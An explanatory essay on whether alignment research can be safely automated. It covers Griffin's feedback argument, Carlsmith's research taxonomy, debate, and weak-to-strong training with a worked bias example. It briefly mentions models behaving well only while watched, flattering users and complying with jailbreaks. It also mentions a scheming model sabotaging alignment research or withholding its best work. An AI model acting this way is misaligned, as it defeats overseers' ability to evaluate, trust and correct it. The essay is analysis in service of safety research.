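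Developers who want to make AI more capable have many ways to test a research idea. Even if they can't tell whether it is good, they can try it and see whether benchmark scores, or eventually profits, rise. But the direct test of whether a superintelligent system is aligned would be to deploy it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. The safe alternatives, such as asking people whether the research looks good, may not measure the right thing.

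Drug companies face a similar problem when they choose a target, because a screen can't test whether what it measures matters to patients. Even the hepatitis C screen, which led to a protein few chemists would have chosen, depended on researchers deciding to look for compounds that stopped the virus from copying itself. Likewise, more experiments on an alignment proxy can't show whether it predicts how a much more capable model will behave. But a drug company that chooses the wrong target finds out in a clinical trial and loses only that project.

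Griffin's argument doesn't apply to most of the failures agents have worked on so far. Developers can watch a deployed model flatter its users or comply with a jailbreak, and then fix the problem. They can also introduce a stronger model gradually, with limited access and close monitoring, much as a first drug trial begins with small doses. Unlike a drug, though, a model might behave well only while people are watching, and gradual release would then be less informative.

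The argument also implies that if capabilities work has safe, direct feedback and alignment work does not, mass experimentation will speed up capabilities more. Griffin warns that alignment could then fall behind even if the problem is solvable in principle. He thinks the main uncertainty is whether researchers can find alignment tasks with reasonably safe and reasonably direct feedback. He also contributed substantially to the Bowkis paper, so the two arguments are not independent.

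### Using measurable work to improve judgement

Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a way around part of the problem. Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a metric has improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or makes new predictions that hold up. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about future AI, they rely almost entirely on careful thought, and their record is much worse.

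Much of alignment research is experimental and so resembles normal science. Carlsmith expects people to be able to evaluate this kind of research, and wants agents to do a great deal of it. Some of that work would improve the tools for evaluating everything else. For example, agents could study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, or how to detect scheming.

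The rejected papers support Carlsmith on evaluation. The two reviewers rated their confidence in their verdicts at 4 and 5 out of 5. The obstacle was that the agents couldn't yet do good enough research, and better models may overcome it.

Some of the work Carlsmith proposes could be scored. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for other people. Researchers could then measure how often non-experts reach the experts' verdict with a particular kind of AI assistance. Hundreds of agents could search for better forms of assistance, using mass experimentation to improve people's judgement.

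The hard part is the last step, from helping novices judge as well as experts to helping experts judge work that no person understands. Carlsmith doubts that current techniques could let an average online worker evaluate new string theory research. In debate, a leading technique, two AI systems argue and a person decides a single disputed point. Bowkis and colleagues think debate suits claims that follow logically from their parts, but existing versions have no good way to combine uncertain and correlated evidence, as a safety assessment must.

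Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that poor evaluation also holds back commercial uses of AI, which gives companies a reason to invest in improving it. The solution could still come too late, after AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. A scheming model could also sabotage alignment research or withhold its best work. Carlsmith concludes that researchers have "a real shot" but could plausibly fail.

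Leike sets a nearer goal, an automated researcher at human level. It doesn't have to go far beyond what people can do, so developers can train it on data collected from alignment researchers. It could then work out how to align more capable systems. Leike is also optimistic because researchers have had to push hard to make current models misaligned, and could then correct them with more training. But he acknowledges that there has been little progress on improving models at fuzzy tasks, and considers this one of the plan's biggest weaknesses.

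Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually make it possible to train agents on work that humans judge imperfectly. This hope is reasonable when the teacher and the student make different mistakes, because the student's knowledge can then correct the teacher's labels.

Shared mistakes are harder to correct. In the earlier example of the EM posterior method, the teacher picked reply A 70% of the time when A was better and 40% of the time when B was better. Suppose B is better, but the strong model has the same bias as its teacher and gives A a 70% chance of being better. When the teacher also picks A, the calculation raises that chance to 80%, making the model more confident in the wrong answer. Models learn much of what they know from human writing, so they probably share many of the mistakes people make about research.

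When people can't judge research reliably, they also have no correct answers to score a method against, so they can't calculate the performance gap recovered. Developers would have to find a method on measurable tasks and trust that it carries over. Anthropic learned that its April method brought no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4 only because it had a held-out score for that model.
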